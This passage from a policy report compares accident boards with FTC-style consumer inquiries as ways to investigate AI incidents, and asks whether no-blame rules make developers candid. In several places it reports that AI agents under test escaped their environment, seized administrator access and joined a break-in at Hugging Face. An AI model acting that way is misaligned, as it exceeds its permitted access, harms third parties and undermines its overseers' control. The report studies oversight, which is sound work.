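Both companies eventually lost, which shows that the subpoenas had legal force, but they were slow to take effect. A frontier developer could afford similar litigation, and some of the evidence would lose its value much faster than refinery records. The ExxonMobil case also suggests that disputes are likely to arise over near misses. The company did not refuse 324 of the 380 requests, and the dispute that reached the appeals court was about the near miss. An AI incident law would need to state clearly that investigators may ask about near misses, or developers could argue the point for years.

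### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power. Its inquiry into Microsoft is probably the best test so far of how much investigators can learn from a large technology company when they can only request information.

In mid-2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's online email service and read the mail of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They forged login credentials using a secret digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

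The Department of Homeland Security published the board's report in April 2024 and said Microsoft had cooperated fully. The board still concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, listed a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate. It could not penalise Microsoft, but it used much harsher language than the NTSB usually does.

The board never learned how or when the hackers had obtained the key, and Microsoft did not know either. The company had said in 2023 that it no longer had logs that would show the theft. A subpoena could not have recovered them, so compulsory powers might not have helped, but an earlier duty to keep such records might have.

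The inquiry uncovered a problem with Microsoft's public account. In September 2023 the company had said that the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a system fails. It later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

Microsoft was therefore more candid with the board than with the public, which counts in favour of voluntary inquiries. But it had unusual reasons to cooperate, because the US government was a victim of the breach and one of Microsoft's most important customers. A developer that sold little to the government might answer fewer questions, as some companies did in Japan.

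On 20 January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the board's. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks, and had not published its findings. Later that year, Democratic senators urged the department to re-establish the board.

The board was easy to close because it was created by executive order. Congress created the NTSB and the CSB by statute, so a president cannot lawfully abolish either without Congress. An AI accident board would also need to be created by statute for companies to expect it to outlast a change of government.

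### Investigating automated vehicles

Accident boards have some experience with software that acts on its own. After a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a lorry in Florida in 2016, NTSB investigators had to rely on Tesla to decode the car's data because no commercially available tool could read it. The board later recommended that the government define a standard set of data for crashes involving automated vehicles.

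In March 2018 another Tesla using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. During the investigation, Tesla published information from the car's logs and suggested that the driver had ignored warnings. In April the NTSB removed the company as a party to the investigation for releasing information without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to leave because the rules prevented it from informing the public.

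Tesla lost its inside role when it was removed, but the board could still subpoena it to answer questions. In 2020 the board attributed the crash to both Autopilot's limitations and the driver's distraction. If the inquiry had depended on Tesla's consent, the board could have lost access to much of the evidence when the company left.

Uber remained a party to the Tempe investigation, which is a closer parallel to an AI incident. The test car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators could establish this only because Uber had logged the software's classifications as they changed.

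The NTSB's more recent cases include two fatal crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In January 2026 the board opened an investigation into Waymo after the company's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo reported no collisions in those events, so the investigation largely concerns near misses.

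The board can investigate only a few such cases. Its budget request covers 36 full-time posts for highway safety, and that office published eight investigation reports in the year to September 2025. Staffing across the whole board fell from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 by September 2025. The board also says in the request that advanced automation and AI have made investigations harder and require new training and tools.

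Britain is setting up investigators before self-driving vehicles become common. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving these vehicles to understand and reduce the risks, without establishing blame or liability. They will have compulsory powers, and obstructing them will be an offence. Other parts of the Act deal with sanctions, including the power to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record to judge yet.

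These inspectors may become the closest thing to an accident board for AI, but they will cover only vehicles on British roads, so an incident like the Hugging Face breach would be outside their remit.

### What aviation has and AI lacks

Airliners must carry flight data and cockpit voice recorders that meet common standards, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to log, in what format and for how long. An investigator might find that a developer never kept an agent's written reasoning, or might need the developer's own software to interpret the records. These problems make an investigation harder but not impossible. The AAIB, which dates from 1915, investigated crashes for decades before airliners carried flight recorders. Governments could also require developers to keep standard records, much as they did with airlines.

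The NTSB can avoid punishing anyone partly because aviation has a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which can act on the same facts. In a country with no AI regulator, a no-blame investigation might be the only official response to a serious incident. Victims and legislators would probably press the investigators to punish companies as well.

England recently considered combining safety investigation and regulation in health care. A 2025 review recommended moving the work of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services, and ministers included the change in a bill. The CQC warned that its investigators would hold safety information that its regulatory staff did not know about and could not act on, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*.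 The two sides might even have faced each other in court.

Dr Benneyworth, representing HSSIB, told Parliament that organisations across the country invite HSSIB to visit when it opens an investigation, and worried that the changes might affect this (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*). HSSIB had an interest in its own survival, but patient safety managers also feared that staff would share information less openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet now lists preserving HSSIB's current legal status among the proposals.

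The same conflict could arise with AI. Japan's planned amendment, for example, would let the government both question developers about incidents and order them to change their safeguards. Developers would know that their answers could lead to an order.

Transport investigators also share a technical vocabulary. When a coach carrying high school students crashed in Wawayanda, New York, in 2023, the NTSB traced the accident to a tyre whose tread had separated and casing had ruptured after long use at low pressure and an earlier impact. Engineers from different companies can agree on what those terms mean and test whether they apply. AI investigators can often list the commands that an agent ran, but they have no comparably settled way to describe why the model chose them. Developers also classify incidents differently. A shared vocabulary may develop as investigators handle more cases, which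 is one reason to begin investigating before the methods are mature.

The last difference may be the hardest to overcome. An airline can't conceal a crash that kills its passengers, so the NTSB almost always knows when there is something to investigate. But an AI agent can break out of a test environment and leave traces only in the developer's own logs, and investigators can't subpoena evidence about an event they haven't heard of.

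## Inquiries by consumer protection agencies

A consumer protection agency can start an inquiry without an accident. Complaints, press reports or a worrying trend in an industry may be enough. The agency investigates whether a company misled or harmed people. Unlike an accident board, it may later use what it learns in a case against that company.

If a chatbot told several people to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, an accident board would ask why the model gave that advice and why the developer's tests missed the problem. A consumer agency would ask what the developer had promised its customers, how many of them fell ill, and what the developer's managers knew. Both would want the test results, but the agency might want them mainly to show that the advertising was false.

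In the United States this work falls largely to the FTC, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. According to the FTC's overview of its powers, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. Since the injury only has to be likely, an unfairness case could in principle cover a near miss.

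The Hugging Face breach does not fit these definitions well. OpenAI was testing the agents, so no customer was using them, and the immediate victim was another company. The FTC could argue that the breach was likely to injure people who kept data on Hugging Face, or that OpenAI had misled its customers about its safeguards. Either argument would shift the inquiry towards customers and advertising and away from how the agents got out.

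### Studies under section 6(b)

The FTC can order companies to file "annual or special" reports and answer questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. Its commissioners approve the orders by vote.

A 6(b) order can cover a wide range of subjects, but the FTC can use it only to get written information, not to question an executive in person. A study of ten or more companies normally needs clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which may be why FTC studies often cover fewer. This requirement would be a small obstacle for AI because there are few American frontier developers.

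Because the FTC can require "annual" reports, it could order each frontier developer to report every year on any occasion when an agent left its test environment, even if it did no damage. Officials could then learn about incidents that left traces only in a developer's own logs, without first having heard of them. They would still depend on the developer to notice and record its incidents, and to answer honestly.

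A frontier developer would barely notice the daily penalty for ignoring an order, so the threat that matters is a court order to comply.

The FTC can often keep commercial secrets out of its published reports by combining companies' answers or leaving out their names. That works well for an industry with hundreds of firms, but with five or six frontier developers, readers could probably guess which company had the unusual incident. The FTC might therefore have to leave out the most instructive details.

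A company that answers a 6(b) order can still face enforcement later. TechYes reports that Commissioner Meador, discussing a study of AI chatbots, argued that the commission should not hesitate to act if "appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries" later showed a violation.

### Civil investigative demands

When the FTC suspects a violation, its consumer protection staff use civil investigative demands. The FTC explains that its Bureau of Consumer Protection can't use ordinary subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, though journalists usually call these demands subpoenas. The demands reach somewhat further than subpoenas do. Investigators can use them to require written answers and physical objects, and can serve them on companies outside the United States. An AI developer might therefore have to explain its logs in writing as well as hand them over.

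Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the FTC first passes a resolution that authorises compulsory powers, and any one commissioner can then issue demands under it. In November 2023 the FTC passed a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services, so it doesn't need a new vote for each AI company it wants to investigate.

There is no daily penalty for ignoring a civil investigative demand, so the FTC has to rely on the courts to enforce one. A company under investigation has another reason to cooperate, because the FTC will decide whether to sue it and what settlement to accept.

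According to a 2017 article in Antitrust magazine written to advise companies, FTC staff tend to distrust what a company under investigation says in its own defence. They give more weight to documents that employees wrote in the ordinary course of business, and they are more likely to believe an executive than an outside lawyer. If a company misstates a fact, staff will be suspicious of everything it says afterwards. The article also says that some investigations open with an "access letter", which requests documents and information.

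FTC investigations are generally not public, although staff can tell potential witnesses that one exists. The law also exempts the evidence from freedom of information requests, but the FTC can use it in court.

Under a 2006 law, the FTC can also share confidential material with foreign law enforcement bodies in consumer protection cases, and can use its own powers to gather evidence for them. This might help a government like Japan's, which had trouble getting answers from X about Grok. Japan's consumer agency would probably have a stronger claim to such help than its Cabinet Office, because the 2025 AI law gives the Cabinet Office nothing to enforce.

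Secrecy protects companies that have done nothing wrong, but the public may learn very little as a result. In July 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long civil investigative demand. The agency asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, and about a software bug that had exposed some users' chats and payment details. Two years later the FTC had announced no findings and no case, whereas an accident board would normally have published a report by then.

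### The FTC's AI studies

The FTC's first study of frontier developers was about competition. In January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about cloud computing companies' large investments in AI developers. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025.

The staff described contracts that outsiders had known little about. Some gave the investor a share of the developer's revenue, rights to be consulted on certain decisions, or access to sensitive technical information. Some required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to obtain computing power.

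The inquiry shows that the FTC can compel frontier developers to reveal confidential arrangements and then publish a useful general account of them, although it did not concern an AI incident. It took about a year, which is quicker than many accident investigations, but the staff were mostly describing contracts and didn't have to reconstruct a technical failure.

The next study dealt more directly with safety. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they handled the risks of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The commissioners approved the orders unanimously, according to The Washington Times (2025).

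The FTC did not need a particular incident to start this study. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots might affect children's mental health, as the law firm DLA Piper's memo *AI companion bots* (2025) recounts, and interest from politicians and the press had been growing. In its announcement, the FTC said it wanted to know what the companies had done to evaluate their chatbots' safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks.

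An accident investigator would also ask some of the FTC's questions. According to *FTC issues orders to companies providing AI chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the agency asked how the companies test and monitor for harm before and after release, how they reduce it, and how their systems turn a user's message into a reply. The FTC also asked how the companies develop and approve characters and how they make money from users' engagement. The question about money is easy to overlook in a technical inquiry, but if a company earns more when a lonely teenager keeps talking, that could help explain why its chatbot doesn't end the conversation.

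The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. It is unclear whether the FTC has since published a report on their responses. The law doesn't require it to publish one, whereas the NTSB has to report on the accidents it investigates.

### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading American AI companies over the potential dangers of their technology. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation started before an unreleased OpenAI model got out of control. If that incident was the Hugging Face breach, the breach didn't prompt the investigation, though it has presumably shaped it since.

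The FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent the demands and that they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

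The FTC could compare the safety claims in the requested marketing materials with the company's incident records, and a large enough gap might amount to deception. In an accident investigation, those materials would be of very little use to an engineer trying to find out why an agent escaped.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency didn't name them. Testimony is valuable after an AI incident because logs may show that someone overrode an alert but not why. The FTC could have obtained a written explanation through a 6(b) order, but lawyers would probably have checked it, whereas an investigator questioning the person directly can follow up on a vague answer.

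The demands for testimony came on the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors. The company had warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It also expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. The investigation was therefore a commercial risk that Anthropic had to explain in public even before the FTC had found anything.

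Any penalties are a long way off. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post that relays press reports, correctly notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the FTC generally can't obtain them for a first unfair or deceptive act. The company must have broken an earlier order or a specific rule, or knowingly done something that the commission had already ruled unlawful in another company's case. A more likely first result is an order or settlement that restricts what the company does next. As of early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have announced any findings or brought a case.

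#### What it means for outside evaluators

The investigation also extends to METR, which OpenAI allowed to examine the Hugging Face breach. METR could be included as a source of evidence, since the FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. The FTC's limited power to act against non-profits also makes METR more likely to be a witness than a target.

A developer that expects an enforcement agency to obtain its evaluator's notes might share less with the evaluator, or put its lawyers in charge of the exchange. OpenAI, for example, could decide what METR saw but has no control over what METR must later give the FTC. The problem would be smaller with an accident board whose evidence is protected.

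The FTC can ask about subjects left out of an investigation that a company invites. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that METR acknowledged its report did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of the company's own investigation. The FTC asked both companies for documents on safeguards.

Nguyen and colleagues argue more broadly that investigators should begin with management's decisions. Words such as "rogue" suggest that the agents were responsible, they say, and an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. For example, after a monitoring alert on 5 July showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, OpenAI put partial fixes in place and resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face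 began three days later.

This is a good argument for asking who decided to resume the tests, what they knew and whether anyone objected, but a weaker one against studying the model. OpenAI could replace every manager involved and still not know why hundreds of agents joined an attack, or whether another company's agents would do the same. Accident boards also examine management, as the NTSB's findings about Greyhound show. They differ from the FTC mainly in what they do with such findings.

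The FTC's independence is also open to question. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told the AI industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. He therefore helps make policy for the companies his agency is investigating. Anthropic has already suggested that the government treats it worse than other companies. An investigator with no part in policy would be less open to that complaint, though Ferguson's two roles don't show that the investigation is unfair.

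### Japan's no-blame investigator inside a consumer agency

Japan's Consumer Safety Investigation Commission combines the two models. It has operated within the Consumer Affairs Agency since October 2012 and investigates accidents that threaten consumers' lives or health. According to its one-page English summary, it covers products, food, facilities and services, except for transport accidents that another board handles.

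Under Japan's *Consumer Safety Act* (2009, as amended in 2014; Japanese Law Translation), the commission investigates causes when this is necessary to prevent bodily harm from occurring or spreading. It can investigate both accidents and situations likely to cause them. Unlike aviation's Annex 13, the Act doesn't expressly rule out assigning blame, but it states that the commission's powers are not for criminal investigation.

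Anyone can ask the commission to investigate. Its investigators can require reports, enter business premises, examine documents, summon people for questioning and take custody of evidence. They can also order a company to preserve evidence or leave it where it is. The Act forbids employers from dismissing or mistreating anyone for complying with these measures or requesting an investigation. That protection could matter at an AI developer, where a single engineer might know what went wrong.

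The penalties are small. A company can be fined up to 300,000 yen (about $1,900) for sending a false report, refusing an inspection or failing to produce an item that the commission has demanded. The same limit applies to false answers, but the Act sets no fine for sending no report or giving no answer. When the Consumer Affairs Agency uses its own inspection power, staying silent can bring a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The commission's no-blame investigators can therefore compel access and documents, but they have less power than the agency to compel answers.

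The Consumer Affairs Agency's 2018 review of the commission's first five years found that it had never used its compulsory powers, because voluntary cooperation had produced enough information. Companies may have cooperated because they expected to stay anonymous and so had less to lose by helping; fear of a $1,900 fine is unlikely to be the reason. The commission usually leaves companies out of its reports when the same danger exists across similar products. Among its own investigations in that period, it had named a company only over an accident in which a lift moved with its doors open. A frontier developer would find it much harder to stay anonymous, so it may have less reason to cooperate voluntarily.

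In one completed investigation, the Consumer Safety Investigation Commission (2025) studied 134 fatal falls of children under six from their homes between 1993 and 2024. The child fell from a balcony in 92 cases, most often at age three, and from a window in 42, most often at age one. A parent or guardian was at home in 65 cases and out in 55, and there was no information on the other 14.

The investigators examined the deaths together instead of treating each as a lapse of supervision, so they could look at factors that no single family controlled. These included how high a small child can reach and climb, and the fact that Japan's building law doesn't set standards for homes specifically with children in mind. The same approach could suit harms from chatbots, where each case may look like one unhappy user until someone compares many cases.

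The commission also has weaknesses. It has at most seven members, all part-time. Investigations in its first five years took from 11 months to three years and eight months. By September 2017 it had received 268 requests from the public, eight of which had led to an investigation or a review. It advises the prime minister and government ministries, which then have to persuade or order companies to act. About a year after each report, it questions the ministries in public about what they have done.

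The commission's independence rests on both law and office practice. By statute, members exercise their powers independently, and the review describes their support staff as separate from the agency's enforcement staff. But a pamphlet from the Consumer Affairs Agency (2026) places those support staff in the division that administers the product safety laws. The commission doesn't publish its raw evidence, but the part of the Act that governs the commission doesn't explicitly bar the agency from using that evidence in enforcement. A government copying the model for AI would do better to include such a bar in the statute.

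If a companion chatbot contributed to a child's death, the commission could probably investigate, because its remit covers services as well as products. The Hugging Face breach would fall outside that remit because it involved no bodily harm.

### Which inquiry suits which question

The table compares an accident board on the NTSB model with a consumer inquiry on the FTC model.

| | Accident board | Consumer inquiry |
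|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find causes and prevent a recurrence | Find out whether a company misled or harmed people |
| Trigger | An accident or a serious near miss | Complaints, press reports, a suspected violation, or a decision to study an industry |
| Compulsion | Subpoenas and access to the site, enforceable in court | Written answers, documents and testimony, enforceable in court |
| Protection of evidence | Varies: the NTSB publishes most facts, other boards keep witness statements secret | Confidential, but open to use in enforcement |
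| Technical staff | Its own engineers, plus specialists from the companies involved | Mainly lawyers and economists, with some technologists |
| Speed | Often one to two years, with urgent advice sooner | Weeks for first answers, about a year for a study, longer for a contested case |
| Publication | A full report with causes and recommendations | Optional for a study; often nothing from an investigation unless there is a case |
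| Later use | Safety recommendations; in the US, damages suits can't use the board's report | Lawsuits, settlements and orders; other agencies may also receive the evidence |

An accident board is better suited than a consumer protection agency to questions about how an AI incident happened, such as which safeguard failed first, why nobody stopped the agents sooner, and whether other developers' systems have the same weakness. The people who can answer are mostly engineers, and they may need to speculate and admit mistakes. That is hard to do in front of an agency that could quote the admission in a lawsuit.

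A consumer inquiry is better than an accident investigation when the main issue is what a company told people or did to them. If a developer advertised a safeguard that didn't exist, or kept selling a chatbot after learning that it was hurting children, a technical account of the model wouldn't address that conduct. Somebody also has to count the victims and decide whether the company owes them anything, which accident boards don't do.

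A 6(b) study suits questions about a whole industry, such as how often agents leave their test environments or how long developers keep transcripts. An accident board studies a few events in depth and can easily mistake an unusual event for a typical one. The FTC could ask every major American developer the same questions at once, though it would need technical help to write them well. For example, if it asked only about "escapes", one company might count every blocked attempt and another only the agents that reached the internet.

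Many serious incidents raise both kinds of question. The United States has no board that investigates AI incidents alongside the FTC, as the NTSB investigates aviation accidents alongside the FAA. For now, much of the most detailed evidence about the 2026 incidents may go to an agency that is looking for legal violations. If the agency finds none, it may never publish the technical lessons.

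## Whether freedom from punishment makes companies candid

An agency can compel a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily compel candour, which means telling an investigator what matters, including unflattering facts and facts nobody asked about. Supporters of no-blame investigation argue that people will reveal more if they don't expect to be punished for it.

The argument has four premises:

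1. People withhold facts because they fear sanctions.
2. The investigator can credibly remove that fear.
3. No other motive for silence is strong enough to replace it.
4. Speaking then costs less than staying silent.

All four have to be true. If the last alone were false, a company with nothing to fear from the investigator could still stay silent, because speaking would leave it worse off.

An engineer and a company also have different things to lose. Suppose an engineer switched off an alert the night before an AI agent escaped from a test. She may fear for her job, or for her licence if her profession has one. Her employer may fear a fine, but it also has to consider trade secrets, lawsuits, its reputation and its share price. If the government promised not to fine anyone, the company could still sack her, and it would still have most of its own reasons to keep quiet.

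Legal protection tends to go to companies first. In an economic analysis of corporate crime, Angelucci and Han observe that schemes that reward companies for reporting often also shield the employees involved. Schemes for employees who report are rare, and they don't treat the employer's penalty consistently. An engineer who talks to an investigator might therefore protect herself but expose her employer, which gives the employer a reason to keep her away from the investigator.

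### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. That December TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the United incident among the events that led to the system.

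United may not have been hiding anything. It had no routine channel for telling its competitors about a near miss, and a promise of immunity would not have created that channel.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in spring 1975 and within months arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, which can't suspend anyone's licence. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current terms, explains that having a third party handle the reports keeps reporters anonymous and so brings in more information.

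A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made a mistake sends NASA a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA removes the names, sends the identifying slip back to the reporter as a receipt, and destroys the original report. The FAA has promised not to seek these reports or use them for enforcement, and it says NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

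If the FAA learns about the mistake from another source, it can record a violation, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the person's licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified. The person must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it on with the name attached.

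This protects people who report near misses, but the protection ends when there is an accident. A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer who reported that an agent had tried to leave its test environment, but perhaps not one whose agent had broken into another company's systems.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 reports in total and issued 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a large X on the pavement because pilots might not see it in bad weather. Few pilots would have told their licensing authority that they had nearly taken a wrong turn.

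Many people report their own mistakes under this arrangement, but the numbers can't show how much of that is due to the immunity. There was no comparison group, air traffic grew, and filing a report online became easy. Several people may also report the same event, and nobody knows how many events go unreported. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, advises caution about statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

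SKYbrary also mentions that many American airlines now monitor flight data and give pilots incentives to write a report when the data may have triggered an alert. These pilots have little to gain from silence because the airline may already know what happened. Some reporting that seems to show trust in the system may therefore happen because pilots know they are being recorded.

The immunity pilots get for reporting a mistake to NASA is worth having only because the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, so keeping quiet is a risk. NASA's system is therefore evidence for rewarding people who report, but much weaker evidence for abolishing penalties for everyone. A government that has no sanctions for AI incidents cannot offer this kind of reward, since a company that stays silent is as safe from punishment as one that reports.

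Aviation companies get a different deal from individuals. Under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), manufacturers can disclose apparent violations directly to the regulator. *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, an article on a similar programme in the trade publication AviationPros, warns that the FAA need not accept the deal and can shut down a company it doubts is qualified to operate, even after full disclosure. NASA's two million reports are therefore evidence about individuals, and companies have more reason to doubt the promise made to them.

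### Hospital staff and errors they don't report

Hospitals have also tried to encourage reporting by telling staff that they want to learn from errors, not punish them, but with less impressive results than aviation's. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of harm to a sample of older and disabled patients in the federal Medicare programme who were discharged from hospital in October 2008. The hospitals' own reporting systems had captured about 14 percent of the harmful events.

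Fear was probably not the main reason hospital staff left events unreported. According to the hospitals' administrators, about 62 percent of all the events were ones that staff did not think they needed to report. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time.

The review did not compare hospitals with and without legal protection, so it can't show what protection achieves. It does show that people who are willing to talk can still leave out an important event because they don't recognize its importance. This seems likely to happen with AI too. If an agent tries a password it found in a file and the password fails, a busy engineer may see this as a failed test rather than a near miss.

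### What a company fears besides a penalty

An investigator who can't impose fines can truthfully tell a company that there will be no fine, but others may still sue the company or take its customers.

Fear of lawsuits is the most familiar reason companies might not be candid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, argues that insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers after something goes wrong, and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others never learn from them. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

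One hospital group's experience suggests that this fear can be exaggerated. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study compared one institution before and after the change, so claims may have been falling for other reasons. The case is still relevant to companies because it concerns an organisation rather than an individual, and openness evidently didn't ruin it.

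Michigan could deal with one patient at a time, often in private, but a frontier developer whose agents had exposed the data of thousands of people could not. Its explanation to the first victim would help all the others with their claims.

Competition may be an even stronger motive for silence. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps others defend themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But an AI model usually has to be good to be dangerous, so a rival could take the warning as a sign that the laboratory has made progress, and may bring forward its own next training run.

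The laboratory compares the benefit of the warning with the cost of preparing it and the expected loss from the rival speeding up. That loss is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning is worth 10 to either of two laboratories and the rival will speed up half the time. If the less advanced laboratory would then lose 4 and the more advanced one 15, their expected losses are 2 and 7.5. The less advanced laboratory will warn if preparing the warning costs less than 8, but the more advanced one only if it costs less than 2.5. In Ding's model, more advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often, although investigators would most like to have warnings from them.

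In this model, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often the rival reacts to a public warning. If Ding is right, an investigator who wants a leading developer to be candid should worry about keeping the developer's technical progress secret at least as much as about fines.

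In the model, laboratories also have a reason to speak, because an industry-wide accident would hurt them all. A laboratory may therefore accept some competitive harm to prevent one. When preventing an accident is its only reason to warn, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes provoke the rival. Ding does not test these claims against data, and real developers' warnings often openly advertise their AI models.

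### When silence gives a company away

Silence may also harm a company. If customers and officials assume the worst when it says nothing, it might do better to speak even when no law requires it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this idea in 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, because anyone can check the contents later, but may be vague or say nothing. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state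 the true number.

The same thing could happen with AI incidents. Suppose everyone knew that each developer counted its agents' escapes. A developer with none would say so. Customers would then assume that every silent developer had had at least one, so a developer with exactly one would disclose it to avoid looking worse than it was. This would continue until only the developer with the worst record was silent, and customers could infer its position from that.

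*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies similar reasoning to anyone trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated firm dealing with its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should assume that the firm withholds only very bad news, so the firm does best by disclosing everything. Under those conditions, an inquiry that could only request information would work as well as one with subpoenas.

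AI incidents often fail to meet the conditions for full disclosure. The most important condition is that outsiders know there is something to disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that full disclosure breaks down when a company might be silent because it doesn't know the answer itself. A developer that has reported no escapes may have had none, hidden some, or never looked. Because outsiders can't tell which, the developer has a reason not to look very hard.

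Outsiders must also be able to check what the company tells them. In Grossman's example, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. "Our safeguards worked as intended" has the same problem. A count of escapes is better, but only if developers agree on what an escape is and someone else can inspect the logs.

Full disclosure also requires the cost to companies to be low enough. Small costs don't prevent it, according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026). It becomes impossible only if some companies would be worse off after bearing the cost of disclosure than if investors assumed the worst about them. A developer could easily be in that position if explaining why an agent misbehaved meant revealing how it trained its best model.

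Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player gained from a high guess and couldn't lie. In theory, the second player should treat silence as a sign of the lowest number. But first players revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many second players were not suspicious enough unless they received repeated feedback.

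These results come from people playing a game, and a professional investigator should be harder to fool. But the public rarely learns what a silent company was hiding, so it doesn't get the feedback that made players more suspicious.

The theory works better once an investigator knows about an incident. After the Hugging Face breach, everyone knew that OpenAI had run the agents and presumably had transcripts. If OpenAI had refused to share them, investigators could reasonably have treated the refusal as a bad sign and made it public. Before an incident becomes known, investigators can't infer anything from a company's silence.

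### When reporting is the cheaper choice

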